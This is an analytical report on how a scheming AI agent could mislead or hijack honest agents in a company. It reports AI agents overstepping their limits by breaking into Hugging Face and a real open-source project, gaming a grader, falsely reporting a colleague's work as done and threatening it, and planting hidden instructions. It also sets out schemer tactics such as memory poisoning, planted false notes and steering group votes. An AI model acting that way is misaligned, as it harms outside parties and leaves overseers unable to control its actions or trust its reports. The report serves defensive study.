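| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.5% |
| December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 64.7% |
| December 2026 | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Nvidia) | 94.3% |

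The July and December figures may not be comparable, because Gray Swan has since moved to a second version of the benchmark. Still, a Google model did worst in the first competition and Google models did best about a year later, which suggests that a developer can greatly improve robustness if it tries. The gap between the best and worst models has not closed. Nemotron and Kimi are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A company that used one for even a few of its agents would give a schemer much easier targets.

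Results also depend on where the agent works. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, VentureBeat reported, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% with 200. Additional safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%. For Opus 4.8, a later model, VentureBeat reported from the model card that an adaptive attacker succeeded in 7% of single attempts in coding, or 2% with safeguards, and about 31% of the time in a web browser before safeguards took effect.

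Opus 5 did far better in the browser. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of what the agent would meet in use, the true success rate could be as high as about 2.3% (3 ÷ 129, at 95% confidence), and a schemer wouldn't pick its scenarios at random, so it might succeed more often.

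OpenAI's newer models resist direct prompt injection better than indirect injection, which is the kind a scheming AI uses when it plants instructions in shared files. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) cites OpenAI's October figures, in which GPT-6 Sol was 99.99% robust to direct injection and 97.13% robust to indirect injection. If these are shares of test attacks resisted, about one in 35 indirect injections succeeded. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported the same pattern for GPT-5.6 in August.

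In Gray Swan's latest contest, held in November 2026, participants broke models in 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports success rates ranging from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The contest also allowed other attacks besides prompt injection, so it is better evidence of how persistent attackers fare in general than of how well models resist planted instructions.

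Few experts expect the success rate of prompt injection to reach zero. Schneier writes that preventing it is impossible in the general case, though defenders are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

### Agents that planted instructions unprompted

In nearly all of these tests, people wrote the attacks or built the tools that wrote them. In August 2026, however, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, described an AI agent that tried to manipulate other AIs on its own initiative.

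AISI tested how well agents could break into simulated computer networks, using seven models in a total of 122 runs. It deliberately gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Most of the 19 came from a single sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent.

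That agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented false identities to press one of them to approve the code. It also tried to plant hidden instructions where it reasoned that AI coding assistants might read and obey them. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system, and staff contained the incident within about an hour.

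The agents weren't schemers in the sense used here, because they were trying to complete the task AISI had set. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, as saying, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." AISI had also misconfigured some prompts, so the agents wrongly believed they couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. But agents sometimes broke the rules even when they had everything they needed. AISI can't yet say to what extent the agents believed they were acting in a fictional scenario.

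Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a group that studies scheming, took the incident more seriously. He pointed out that agents from several developers had repeatedly chosen unauthorized routes when those routes looked useful. The incident is good evidence that a current model can think of planting instructions for other AIs without being told to, but much weaker evidence that such instructions would work on a well-trained agent.

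Another part of the incident comes closer to showing that. One agent left public messages inviting other agents working on the same challenge to collaborate, with instructions for reusing accounts and materials it had left behind. Later agents found these and used them. The first agent had no authority over them, but its instructions helped with the task they already had. All the agents wanted the same result, so this wasn't a hijacking, but a schemer could try to make its own instructions look just as helpful.

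### What a scheming colleague adds

Unlike an ordinary attacker, a schemer inside the company has access to shared files and knows its colleagues' work. Dziemian and colleagues tested attackers with similar knowledge, who saw the whole conversation up to the planted text and knew exactly which action they had to cause. The researchers call this more generous to attackers than real conditions, and treat their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is within a single turn. For a schemer, though, the conditions are fairly realistic. It could also plant text in several places or build up a false picture over several exchanges, neither of which the competition allowed.

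A scheming AI may gain a larger advantage from being a trusted colleague. Models learn to distrust a stranger's web page, but they may be more willing to trust a note in their team's own repository from a colleague with a long record of being right. Developers could rank such notes as low as a stranger's web page, but the agents would then struggle to cooperate. Ranking them higher would also give the schemer's notes more influence. Researchers have barely tested this problem. The attack benchmarks that Shahriar and colleagues reviewed concentrate on user requests and tool results, and the outside attacker in Paul and Nandy's tests had no record of good work to exploit.

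A schemer's knowledge of its own model is the least tested of its advantages. The closest evidence comes from GPT-Red, which OpenAI trained specifically to beat OpenAI's models. But GPT-Red learned their weaknesses through extensive practice, which a schemer doing ordinary coding work wouldn't have had. A direct test would compare how well a model attacks copies of itself with how well it attacks equally robust models from other developers.

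A schemer may not need much self-knowledge, because some attacks work on more than one model. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and across several model families, and Zou reports that 15–50% of attacks in the earlier contest also worked on other models. But not all attacks do. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 that worked on Alibaba's Qwen model but on none of the closed-source models.

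Unlike the people in these competitions, a schemer risks exposure with each failure, because a failed injection may stay in a file under the name of the schemer's account. A cautious schemer might therefore make only one or two attempts at each target. In Gray Swan's July benchmark, injections against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time with a single attempt and 20.0% with 15. Rehearsing on a private copy of the target model would reduce this disadvantage.

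## How far false or hostile content spreads through shared context

A scheming AI can also reach many agents by writing something once in the team's shared notes or code. Agents that start work weeks later may read the entry without knowing who wrote it, and they tend to treat it as something the team has already settled. A direct message reaches only one agent, which knows who sent it and usually deals with it straight away.

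Suppose the schemer falsely writes in the project notes that the security team has exempted test servers from login checks. An honest agent later condenses the notes into a page of team rules and keeps the claim. Another honest agent reads the page and turns off a test server's login check. The page lists an agent with no reason to lie as its author, and the schemer's name appears only in an old version of the notes.

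*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) uses the term "laundering" for the loss of information about a claim's doubtful origin. This can happen when an agent summarizes the claim, a trusted tool repeats it, or an attacker makes several sources appear to confirm it. In tests on eight frontier models, laundering attacks beat existing defenses up to 68% of the time.

Some agent software gives stored text even more influence. OpenClaw, a popular open-source program for running agents, keeps an agent's operating instructions in files that it adds to the model's input on every turn, and the agent can edit those files. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues ran OpenClaw agents for two weeks while 20 researchers tried to break them, and saw unsafe practices spread from one agent to another. The experiment went against OpenClaw's advice not to let several people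 use the same agent, so it shows that such spread is possible but not how common it is.

### Facts, orders and silent influence

The line about login checks is a false fact. An agent that believes it keeps doing its own job, but does it wrongly. A hidden instruction works only if the agent obeys text that has no authority over it. Other text can change how an agent behaves without stating anything false or giving an order. In some experiments, this text is just a number with no visible connection to the behavior it changes.

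Filters can search for text that looks like an order, but a false statement looks like a true one. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) added plain false statements to an established test of agent memory. The paper's screening system rejected none of the 360 false memories.

### Poisoned memories

Memory poisoning means planting content in the long-term memory that an agent consults in later tasks. To succeed, an attack must get the content into memory, and the content must then affect a later task. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) measures the success rate of the second step only among attacks that passed the first, so the overall success rate is the first step's rate multiplied by the second's.

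It is usually easy to get false or hostile content into an agent's memory. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes an attack called GhostWriter that got its content saved 98% of the time on average, and the content took effect about 60% of the time. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that researchers planted the memory they wanted in 24 of 25 attempts each on ChatGPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, through the interfaces ordinary customers use.

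A planted memory is much more likely to affect an agent's later work if the new task is on a related topic. In the tests of agents' actions in *Hidden in Memory*, agents retrieved the planted memory 94–98% of the time when the new task was closely related to it, but only 13–18% of the time when it wasn't. The full attack, from planting the memory to changing what the agent did, succeeded in 3–66% of related tasks and at most 5% of distant ones. A scheming AI that shares a task list with its targets can look up what they will work on next, while an outsider has to guess.

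*MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents without defenses and found that poisoning corrupted them 55–67% of the time. Content from other agents and from tools did more damage than content from users, which matters here because a scheming AI would be one of those other agents. Memory that kept entries intact was the most vulnerable, while summarizing entries partly weakened the poison. But summaries can also omit who wrote an entry, which may make false content harder to trace.

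Some earlier results may overstate the danger. MINJA, an attack that works through ordinary queries, reportedly got its content into memory over 95% of the time and succeeded over 70% of the time on most datasets. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) notes that those tests largely used idealized conditions. *MemoryDojo* (2026) compared five memory systems and found that poison reached later tasks in all of them, though to varying degrees. It succeeded more often in the task where the attacker planted it.

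These experiments mostly test a single agent with its own memory, so they give a rough idea of how often poisoned content misleads one agent, but not of how far it spreads through a group.

### Text that asks readers to copy it

*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) was an early demonstration of malicious prompts that copy themselves from one connected agent to the next. Developers have since trained newer models to resist planted instructions.

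In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that spread by open persuasion. An agent that adopts such an idea tries to pass it on. The researchers had a language model write texts expressing such ideas and rewrite them over many generations, keeping the ones that spread best.

In the first experiment, six agents worked on a coding project. The researchers gave one of them an ideology and the aim of spreading it, but it could only send direct messages. After 30 turns, another model read each agent's memory file and counted the agent as infected only if the file clearly advocated the ideology. The idea that AIs should dominate humans spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. A harmless devotion to whales spread among the Haiku agents as well. Adoption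 was low when the first agent could reach the rest of the group only through a single intermediary.

The agents that took up AI supremacy were converts, not unwitting tools. Some dropped their tasks, and some discussed "purging" colleagues that hadn't joined.

The second experiment is closer to hijacking. Agents met in pairs and kept only their files between meetings. Some of the texts contained requests for action, such as running an install script from an unknown source or deleting a user's files. The deletion text described the files as clutter left by a previous user, so an agent could delete them in good faith. This kind of deceptive task request also leads the agent to pass it on to others.

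For each of the four actions they chose, the researchers found texts that spread on both Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The rates stayed fairly steady from meeting to meeting because agents usually copied the text word for word. Ideologies were less stable. After several meetings, a text about American dominance had become a note about the computer's processor and operating system.

The researchers stopped nearly all of this spread by adding a paragraph to the agents' instructions that described self-spreading ideas and told them not to go along with any. They then tried more than 150 texts over 15 generations to get past the warning on Haiku 4.5, but no text spread beyond the first agent it reached. Some warned agents even persuaded infected ones to delete the text. Ordinary tasks also helped, because infected agents busy with them often forgot to pass the idea on.

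Papadopoulos and colleagues also searched about 700,000 posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They found several attempts to start this kind of spread, but none that clearly succeeded. In most cases, a few accounts had written nearly all the posts, and the activity faded when those accounts stopped posting. The researchers conclude that the threat is real but currently limited.

That is good evidence about text containing a request to pass it on, but much weaker evidence about a false line in the project notes, which contains no request and would give a warned agent no reason for suspicion.

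### Influence without a visible message

Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Virus*, studied influence that doesn't depend on a message the reader could understand. Language models have odd hidden associations. For example, a model told to love a certain number may name the lion as its favorite animal more often. The researchers tried all 1,000 three-digit numbers on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, and picked those that most increased its preference for a given animal. They then set up a chain of six agents, each talking only to the next, and told the first to favor one of these numbers and share its love of it. They discarded the conversations, under 1%, in which an agent named the animal.

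Afterward, the researchers asked every agent for its favorite animal. Talking about any number can change the answer, so they also ran the test with random numbers. With the strongest number, the first agent named the lion about 66 times as often as with random numbers, and the last agent about 6 times as often. By the end of the chain, the effect was still statistically significant for only three of the ten animals.

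Because a preference for lions is harmless, *Thought Virus* also tested a chain of three agents on a quiz about common misconceptions. It compared numbers that made the first agent more accurate with numbers that made it less accurate. The average gap in accuracy was 1.0 percentage point for the first agent and 0.4 points for the third. By comparison, openly telling the model to be misaligned cut its accuracy from 78.7% to 63.4%. Effects this small hardly justify the phrase "viral misalignment", which the conference version of the paper dropped from its title.

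Anderson thinks this kind of spread would be much harder to filter or monitor than the kind Papadopoulos and colleagues studied. The texts in their study work only if the reader understands them and agrees, so a model can recognize and refuse them, and a monitor can read them. A favorite number contains no request and looks harmless. It also survives rewording, since it spread through a chain in which each agent wrote its own messages.

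The number is a much weaker tool, though. Its effect fades from agent to agent, unlike that of text that agents copy word for word. The association is also specific to one model, so a number that works on one developer's agents would probably do nothing to another's. A schemer would need to run many private trials on a copy of its target to find a useful number. Moving a quiz score by a point is also a much smaller change in behavior than getting a coding agent to turn off a login check.

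### How many agents one entry affects

A simple model from the study of epidemics shows when content keeps spreading. Let R be the average number of further agents that each affected agent affects:

R = readers per affected agent × chance that a reader adopts the content × chance that an affected agent passes it on

Suppose 8 agents read whatever an affected agent passes on, each reader has a 30% chance of adopting it, and an affected agent has a 50% chance of passing it on. Each affected agent then affects an average of R = 8 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 1.2 others, so spread tends to grow. If better training halves the chance of adoption to 15%, R falls to 0.6. One affected agent then leads on average to 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 affected agents, including itself.

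An R above 1 doesn't guarantee an outbreak. When R is 1.2 in this example, half of the affected agents never pass the content on, so the chain can break near the start. The chance q that spread from one agent dies out satisfies q = 0.5 + 0.5(0.7 + 0.3q)^8, which gives about 82%, though a schemer can start again if that happens. In a company with only 49 honest agents, growth would also slow as more readers had already seen the content.

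In the experiment with pairs of agents, those that had copied the text into their own instructions passed it on 77% of the time, and about 71% of recipients adopted it. Agents that had saved it in another file passed it on only 32% of the time, though about half of recipients still adopted it. At these rates, an agent with the text in its instructions would have to meet about two others for the spread to grow, and an agent with the text in another file would have to meet about six. A company can therefore slow the spread a good deal by not letting agents edit their own standing instructions.

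Agents can also pick up false or hostile content from an environment they share, such as a company's common code repository, without passing it to one another. Anderson treats this as a separate danger. If all 49 honest agents read one false record and each has a 30% chance of adopting it, about 15 of them will adopt it (49 × 0.3). Neither the warning against self-spreading ideas nor a limit on messages between agents would reduce that number.

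The schemer may not need to mislead 15 agents. If only three honest agents can change the servers' access rules, and they err independently, the record has about a 66% chance of misleading at least one of them. A single well-placed entry can therefore help a schemer more than persuasion passed from agent to agent, and with less risk.

### Cleaning, expiry and recorded authorship

Deleting a false entry protects everyone who hasn't read it yet, but it doesn't correct the agents that have already copied the claim into their own notes, or undo the changes they made because of it. Papadopoulos and colleagues warn that once a self-spreading idea has reached many agents, a company may have to reset most of them at about the same time, because any that it misses can reinfect the rest. Deletion also does little about the reason agents wrote something. Anderson notes that the OpenAI agents in the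 Hugging Face incident eventually re-established a message board that the company had cleared without detecting it.

Automatic expiry works even if nobody has spotted the lie. If an entry disappears after a day and only ten agents read it in that time, it misleads about three agents instead of 15, at the same 30% rate. But if an agent summarizes the entry on its last day, the claim gets a new date unless the software gives copies the original's date. Expiry also deletes true notes that agents with short memories need. A schemer could keep rewriting its entry, but each new version would leave more evidence under the schemer's name.

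Recording who wrote each memory helps only if the software uses that information well. The system in *Utility Under Attack* ranked memories by adding a relevance score to a score for trust in the source. At the setting the researchers had shipped, this was statistically indistinguishable from no defense. With more weight on trust, an untrusted memory, no matter how useful, could never outrank a moderately relevant trusted one. The researchers concluded that this way of scoring has no usable setting. They suggest reserving a limited number of places for untrusted memories instead, but they haven't built this.

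Other researchers use authorship to decide what an entry may cause rather than how high it ranks. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that bases an entry's authority on the platform's own records, so careful wording can't give a summary more authority. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* describes a method that fixes each entry's origin when an agent writes it and keeps that origin through later summaries. In the paper's tests, this cut the success rate of direct and laundering attacks to 0% with no loss of legitimate use. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes holding new entries separately as candidates until the software promotes them to trusted memory in a fixed format. This is safer, but agents can no longer write freely to trusted memory.

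These designs help less against a schemer, because its note comes from a colleague and carries an accurate record of its origin. A company could also require a second source to confirm an entry before anyone acts on it. The design with fixed origins does something similar, and it prevents one attacker from posing as several sources. But with a schemer in the company, the second source may be an honest agent that read the false note earlier and repeated it in its own words. That agent has its own account and believes what it wrote. A confirmation should therefore count only if it is based on something outside the shared context.

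## Whether agents defer to other agents when they should not

An honest agent that repeats a false note has usually trusted whoever wrote it. Agents that share work need some of this trust, because an agent that rechecked everything other agents told it would get little else done. Deference becomes a mistake when an agent takes orders from someone with no authority over it, or obeys a legitimate superior's order to do something its principals would forbid. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents took on work from other agents that nobody had put in charge, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

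### Training to take assignments

Subagents defer partly because developers train them to. OpenAI gives its most advanced models a collaboration tool that lets an agent start a few subagents, divide its task among them and exchange information with them. This orchestrating agent normally acts for the user, so a subagent that argued over every assignment would be a nuisance. Training that rewards a team for finishing its work probably also rewards members for accepting their share without asking many questions.

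This habit can carry over to situations where it isn't justified. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI searched the records of its training runs and found that some agents had improvised ways to communicate even when the collaboration tool was off. Typically, one agent left a note in a shared system, often as a reminder to itself. Another agent found the note, realized that another agent was present, and began to cooperate. Such cases were rare, but training then reinforced the behavior. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed about level, while more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, became much more common.

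OpenAI believes the agents carried this over from training with the official tool, where working with others helps. It bases this explanation on its own reading of its models' written reasoning. The explanation accounts for cooperation better than obedience, though a scheming AI could use either.

### Claimed authority

An agent that is willing to obey its principals still has to recognize them. Shapira and colleagues gave each OpenClaw agent in their two-week experiment a human owner, then let other researchers make requests. Two Claude Opus 4.6 agents ran commands, moved files and disclosed the files' contents for a researcher who wasn't their owner and often gave no clear reason. The requests they refused were mainly ones that looked openly suspicious, such as a request for their own configuration files.

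Another agent, Ash, ran on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A researcher complained to Ash about a lost email, blamed it for a breach of privacy and said time was running out. The researcher then asked for a list of recent emails in a precise format. Ash handed over 124 records, most of which had nothing to do with the researcher, and later the contents of nine unrelated emails. The wording of a request could also matter more than what it would reveal. A fourth agent refused to disclose a Social Security number from an email, but forwarded the whole email, including the number, when the researcher asked for the email instead.

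Ash was better at spotting an impostor, but only in the channel where it had already dealt with him. A researcher whose requests Ash had refused changed his display name to that of Ash's owner. In the same channel, Ash noticed that his account number hadn't changed and refused again. When he opened a new private channel under the false name, Ash couldn't see the earlier conversation and accepted him as its owner. It then deleted the files that held its memory and instructions, and let him take over its administration.

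Verified accounts would have stopped this impostor, but they wouldn't have passed on Ash's suspicion. In the company with 50 agents, one agent might refuse a doubtful request from the schemer, but the next agent the schemer asks wouldn't know about the refusal. Even the agent that refused may have forgotten it by its next session.

Appeals to guilt also worked on Ash. It had named six researchers in a public post without asking them, and one of them said he felt violated. He rejected each remedy it offered and demanded a larger one. Ash removed names from its memory, agreed to leave the server and stopped answering other users. But it refused to delete its entire memory file, and when its owner told it that it could stay, it complied at once. A scheming agent could likewise accuse another agent of breaking its work and ask for wider access as compensation. A single message from a real principal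 might undo the damage if the principal noticed in time.

All these requests came from people, not AIs. The researchers were also looking for failures, so the cases show what can happen but not how often. The agents had little reason to expect orders from strangers, whereas colleagues in a company ask each other for help all day, so a request from someone other than the owner is not a warning sign.

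### Threats from AI managers

An agent with real authority can abuse it. In 2026, Compassion in Machine Learning (CaML) tested how AI models treat a colleague that won't cooperate. Each of six models needed simple office work, such as a write-up of meeting notes, from another agent called Atlas, which always politely declined. The model could send another message, report failure or report that the work was done. Its instructions did not tell it to apply pressure.

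In the basic version, the model was Atlas's peer. The four models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek threatened Atlas's existence in 89 of 120 conversations, while the two Claude models did so in one of 60. In versions that didn't show them a scale of pressure, the four non-Claude models made such threats more often as managers (166 of 240 conversations) than as peers (109 of 240). The DeepSeek model also recognized the test more often when it played the manager, which may have affected its behavior.

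Atlas always refused, so the experiment measures how much pressure a manager applies, not whether a subordinate gives in. In the reviews that Smith and colleagues studied, threats were much less effective than lies. A scheming orchestrator would therefore probably get further by relying on its subagents' habit of accepting assignments than by threatening them, and a threat would give them something to report.

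The managers' own reports were also sometimes false. When the Grok and Gemini models had no way to report failure, each claimed in at least 20 of 30 conversations that Atlas had done the work. An orchestrator that accepted such a report would pass the false claim on to everyone who relied on it.

### Agreement with the group

Agents can also defer to a group in which nobody claims any authority. Anthropic's test with groups of four, mentioned earlier, also measures this conformity. The agents discussed a choice and then voted, but only individual members knew the facts that should have decided it. Over 400 runs per model, Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time and other models' groups 17–36%, while single agents with all the facts did so nearly 100% of the time.

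If each of the four group members had tossed a coin, at least three would have picked the right option 31% of the time (5/16). So for most models, the groups did about as well as chance, or worse, on questions that one well-informed member could have answered.

A group can fail in this way because the member with the decisive fact never mentions it, or because the others give it too little weight. The overall score doesn't show which happened. Anthropic compares the result to research showing that people's discussions tend to settle on what everyone already knows. It thinks the models understand in the abstract that consensus isn't necessarily evidence, but don't act on this unless prompted.

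A scheming agent could exploit this without lying. If most of what the group knows favors its proposal, it can keep the discussion on those points and let the one agent with a good objection defer to the others. It could also propose a vote before anyone raises the objection.

Agents may accept a procedure for the same reason they accept a majority. In Anthropic's experiment with a shared codebase, three copies of a model were each told to rewrite the same program in a different language. In several runs, copies of Mythos 5 settled the conflict with a speed contest. The losers treated the result as binding and gave up what their users had asked for, though no user had agreed to the contest. This was far better than sabotage, but the agent working in Rust had looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others and still favor Rust.

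### From a message board to an attack

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed account of the agents' behavior in the Hugging Face incident. METR is a research organization that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying over 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of individual agents' work, including the agents' written reasoning.

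OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must turn a particular software flaw into a working attack and retrieve a secret code as proof. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork, among other things, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

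Some of the tasks were impossible because the flaw in question couldn't lead to the code. On July 8, an agent with one of these tasks used a shared software service to ask other agents for help. Others came across its message, often while looking for ways to cheat. "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board," one reasoned. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages, and by July 13 about 1,200 agents had used the board.

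The agents soon found a way to calculate the secret codes without attacking anything. But they believed that a grader would read the record of their work and reject any code obtained in the wrong way, so they began to look for ways to fool the grader. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up this check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the codes. They had based their belief on a paper about the test, and the agent that founded the board then passed the belief on as fact to another agent that took over its work. The mistake kept hundreds of agents busy for days, even though no schemer had planted it.

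The successor became the board's main organizer. It had the same task as the founder, the founder's notes, and a much larger budget. It sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, which often passed on parts of them. METR estimates that it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, starting at around 20% and falling to around 5% as other coordinators took over. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator. With a sample that small, the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%.

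The coordinator had no formal authority. It gained influence because it had time, knew what others had already tried and offered a plan to agents that were stuck. A scheming agent could gain influence in the same way, by being organized and helpful. A rule that only the official orchestrator may assign work would do little to prevent this if agents ignored the rule whenever another agent had a better plan.

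The coordinator also appointed recruiters to find agents for experiments that would help the group but probably ruin the task of the agent that ran them. The recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and appealed to agents that believed they had already spoiled their own chances by seeing the secret code. One such agent had promised to take part, then tried to delay by two hours. Another agent told it that it had nothing to lose, that the result would "save hundreds", and that it should honor its commitment. The reluctant agent reasoned that its gut told it not to throw away its remaining budget, but apparently went ahead anyway.

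On July 10, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that someone had left exposed online, and shared them on the board. The agents hoped Hugging Face's private data would show them how the grader worked. Early the next morning, the same agent got files out of Hugging Face's servers. After another agent repeated this and posted instructions, the share of the board's agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. Several agents assigned the others to different parts of the attack.

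In total, about 700 agents joined the attack. OpenAI reports that the agents ran commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories. Early on July 12, a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same moment, probably because an outside process shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until July 20, four days after Hugging Face made the attack public.

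### Followers or partners

Most of the agents had reasons of their own to join, so these numbers don't show mass obedience. METR had AI models read the records of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and list every reason each agent seemed to have.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To reach the grader or learn about it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
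| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labor | 25 |
| To reset the program they had to attack | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

METR's staff had no time to check these labels in detail. If they are correct, an assignment or a division of labor influenced only a quarter of the agents, while nearly all were seeking something that the attack might give them.

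Most of these agents were already trying to cheat when they found the board, and many knew that attacking an outside company went beyond anything OpenAI had asked for, so they were closer to colluders than to unwitting tools. Neither METR nor OpenAI identified a schemer among them. An honest agent with a task it can finish would have much less reason to listen to an unfamiliar agent's plan. METR's figures also cover only agents that used the board, a small fraction of those OpenAI launched, so the 90% participation rate is weak evidence about agents in general.

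Deference is more visible in the agents that acted against their own interests. The agent that later tried to delay reasoned, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." Another had a very large budget left and worried that it would forfeit its chance, but it agreed to end its run after other agents urged it to. Both thought their own tasks were probably already lost, so they gave up little by sacrificing themselves. Still, they could have used their remaining time for their own benefit, and METR noticed no agents that simply benefited from others' work without contributing.

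The agents also sometimes relied on claims they hadn't verified. The machines they worked on occasionally restarted without warning. One agent predicted the next wave of restarts from very little evidence, but others quickly showed that it was wrong by posting evidence of their own. Another agent made a similar prediction and persuaded several others to speed up their plans, but the restarts didn't come when it had said they would.

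For more than four days, anyone on the board could post under any name. On July 13, an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted as another agent and triggered an action that nobody wanted. The agents responded by creating their own signature system. At least 19 of them published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages by the end of that day. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Checking it would only have confirmed who gave the order, and the agents had never agreed on who had the authority to give orders.

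### Agents that hesitated or refused

A few agents held back. One concluded that another agent was uploading malicious datasets and decided not to get involved. Another discovered that it could delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but did neither, because this wasn't part of its task and the ethical risk was too great. It still kept using stolen credentials. A third agent abandoned an experiment on the grader near the end of its run, but only because it was worried about its own score.

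One agent dropped a plan after a single objection. It had gained access to an email account and considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It wasn't sure this was appropriate, so it asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the idea, saying it would mean manipulating a real person. Judging by its name, the agent that objected was the same one that had found the Hugging Face credentials and opened the way into the servers. The agents' willingness to listen to each other could therefore restrain them as well as encourage them, but in this case the restraint depended on the first agent choosing to ask. Another agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky step and went ahead when none of them answered.

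METR found that ethical doubts rarely changed what the agents did. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The agent gave both a motive of its own and its peers' behavior as reasons, and we can't tell from the quote which mattered more.

No agent warned a human. METR searched all of its records and found only three to six agents that considered it. Some decided it wasn't their task, and others thought they had no way to reach anybody, though they didn't look for one. Some treated the board as the proper authority. For example, when one agent saw a private key in a log, it called for urgent containment but addressed the call to the other agents.

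Even a warning might not have been enough. On June 27, before the attack, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on its research network. OpenAI says its staff traced the activity to agents from an earlier ExploitGym run, which were using an improvised message board, and that the staff on call advised that the run didn't need to stop.

METR's findings about motives and doubts are uncertain because there was far too much material for three people to read, and they relied heavily on agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. METR didn't catch them lying, but it isn't confident that it would have noticed if they had.

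### OpenAI's explanation and the missing safeguards

OpenAI attributes the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, models that kept going for a very long time, and messages from other agents that drew models away from their goals. The figures on impossible tasks support the first part of this explanation. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to end up on the board. The effect of the messages is harder to isolate because the agents that read them were mostly stuck and had time to spare.

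Researchers could test the role of messages by giving similar agents the same impossible tasks and the same access, but letting only half of them see the board. If far fewer of the agents without the board attacked outside systems, the messages would be a major cause of the attacks. Fake boards with different kinds of messages could then show whether agents respond more to orders, to useful information or to seeing other agents take part.

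The agents also lacked most of the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI had switched off the filters that block dangerous requests to measure what the models could do. The agents also ran without the usual system prompts (standing instructions that tell a model to stay within bounds) and without automatic review of risky actions.

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model breaks into systems outside its task during ExploitGym. It found that using the software and system prompt from its products could reduce this tendency more than 100-fold. For example, if 30% of agents broke in under research conditions, fewer than 0.3% would do so with the product set-up. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary, and its report attributes the improvement to ChatGPT's set-up in one place and to that of Codex, its coding agent, in another. OpenAI also found that the automatic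 review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested.

A drop this large could affect a group even more than a single agent, because the attack grew as agents shared discoveries and recruited one another. With only a few willing participants, it might never have started. Open recruitment like that on the board would therefore be a poor plan for a scheming AI working with agents that have ordinary product safeguards.

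The same safeguards should help less against a deceptive task request. An instruction to stay within bounds works when an agent can tell that an action is out of bounds, as many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face could. But if a colleague falsely says that the security team has approved a change to an access rule, the change looks like ordinary work. An automatic reviewer might also approve the change unless it could check the claim independently.

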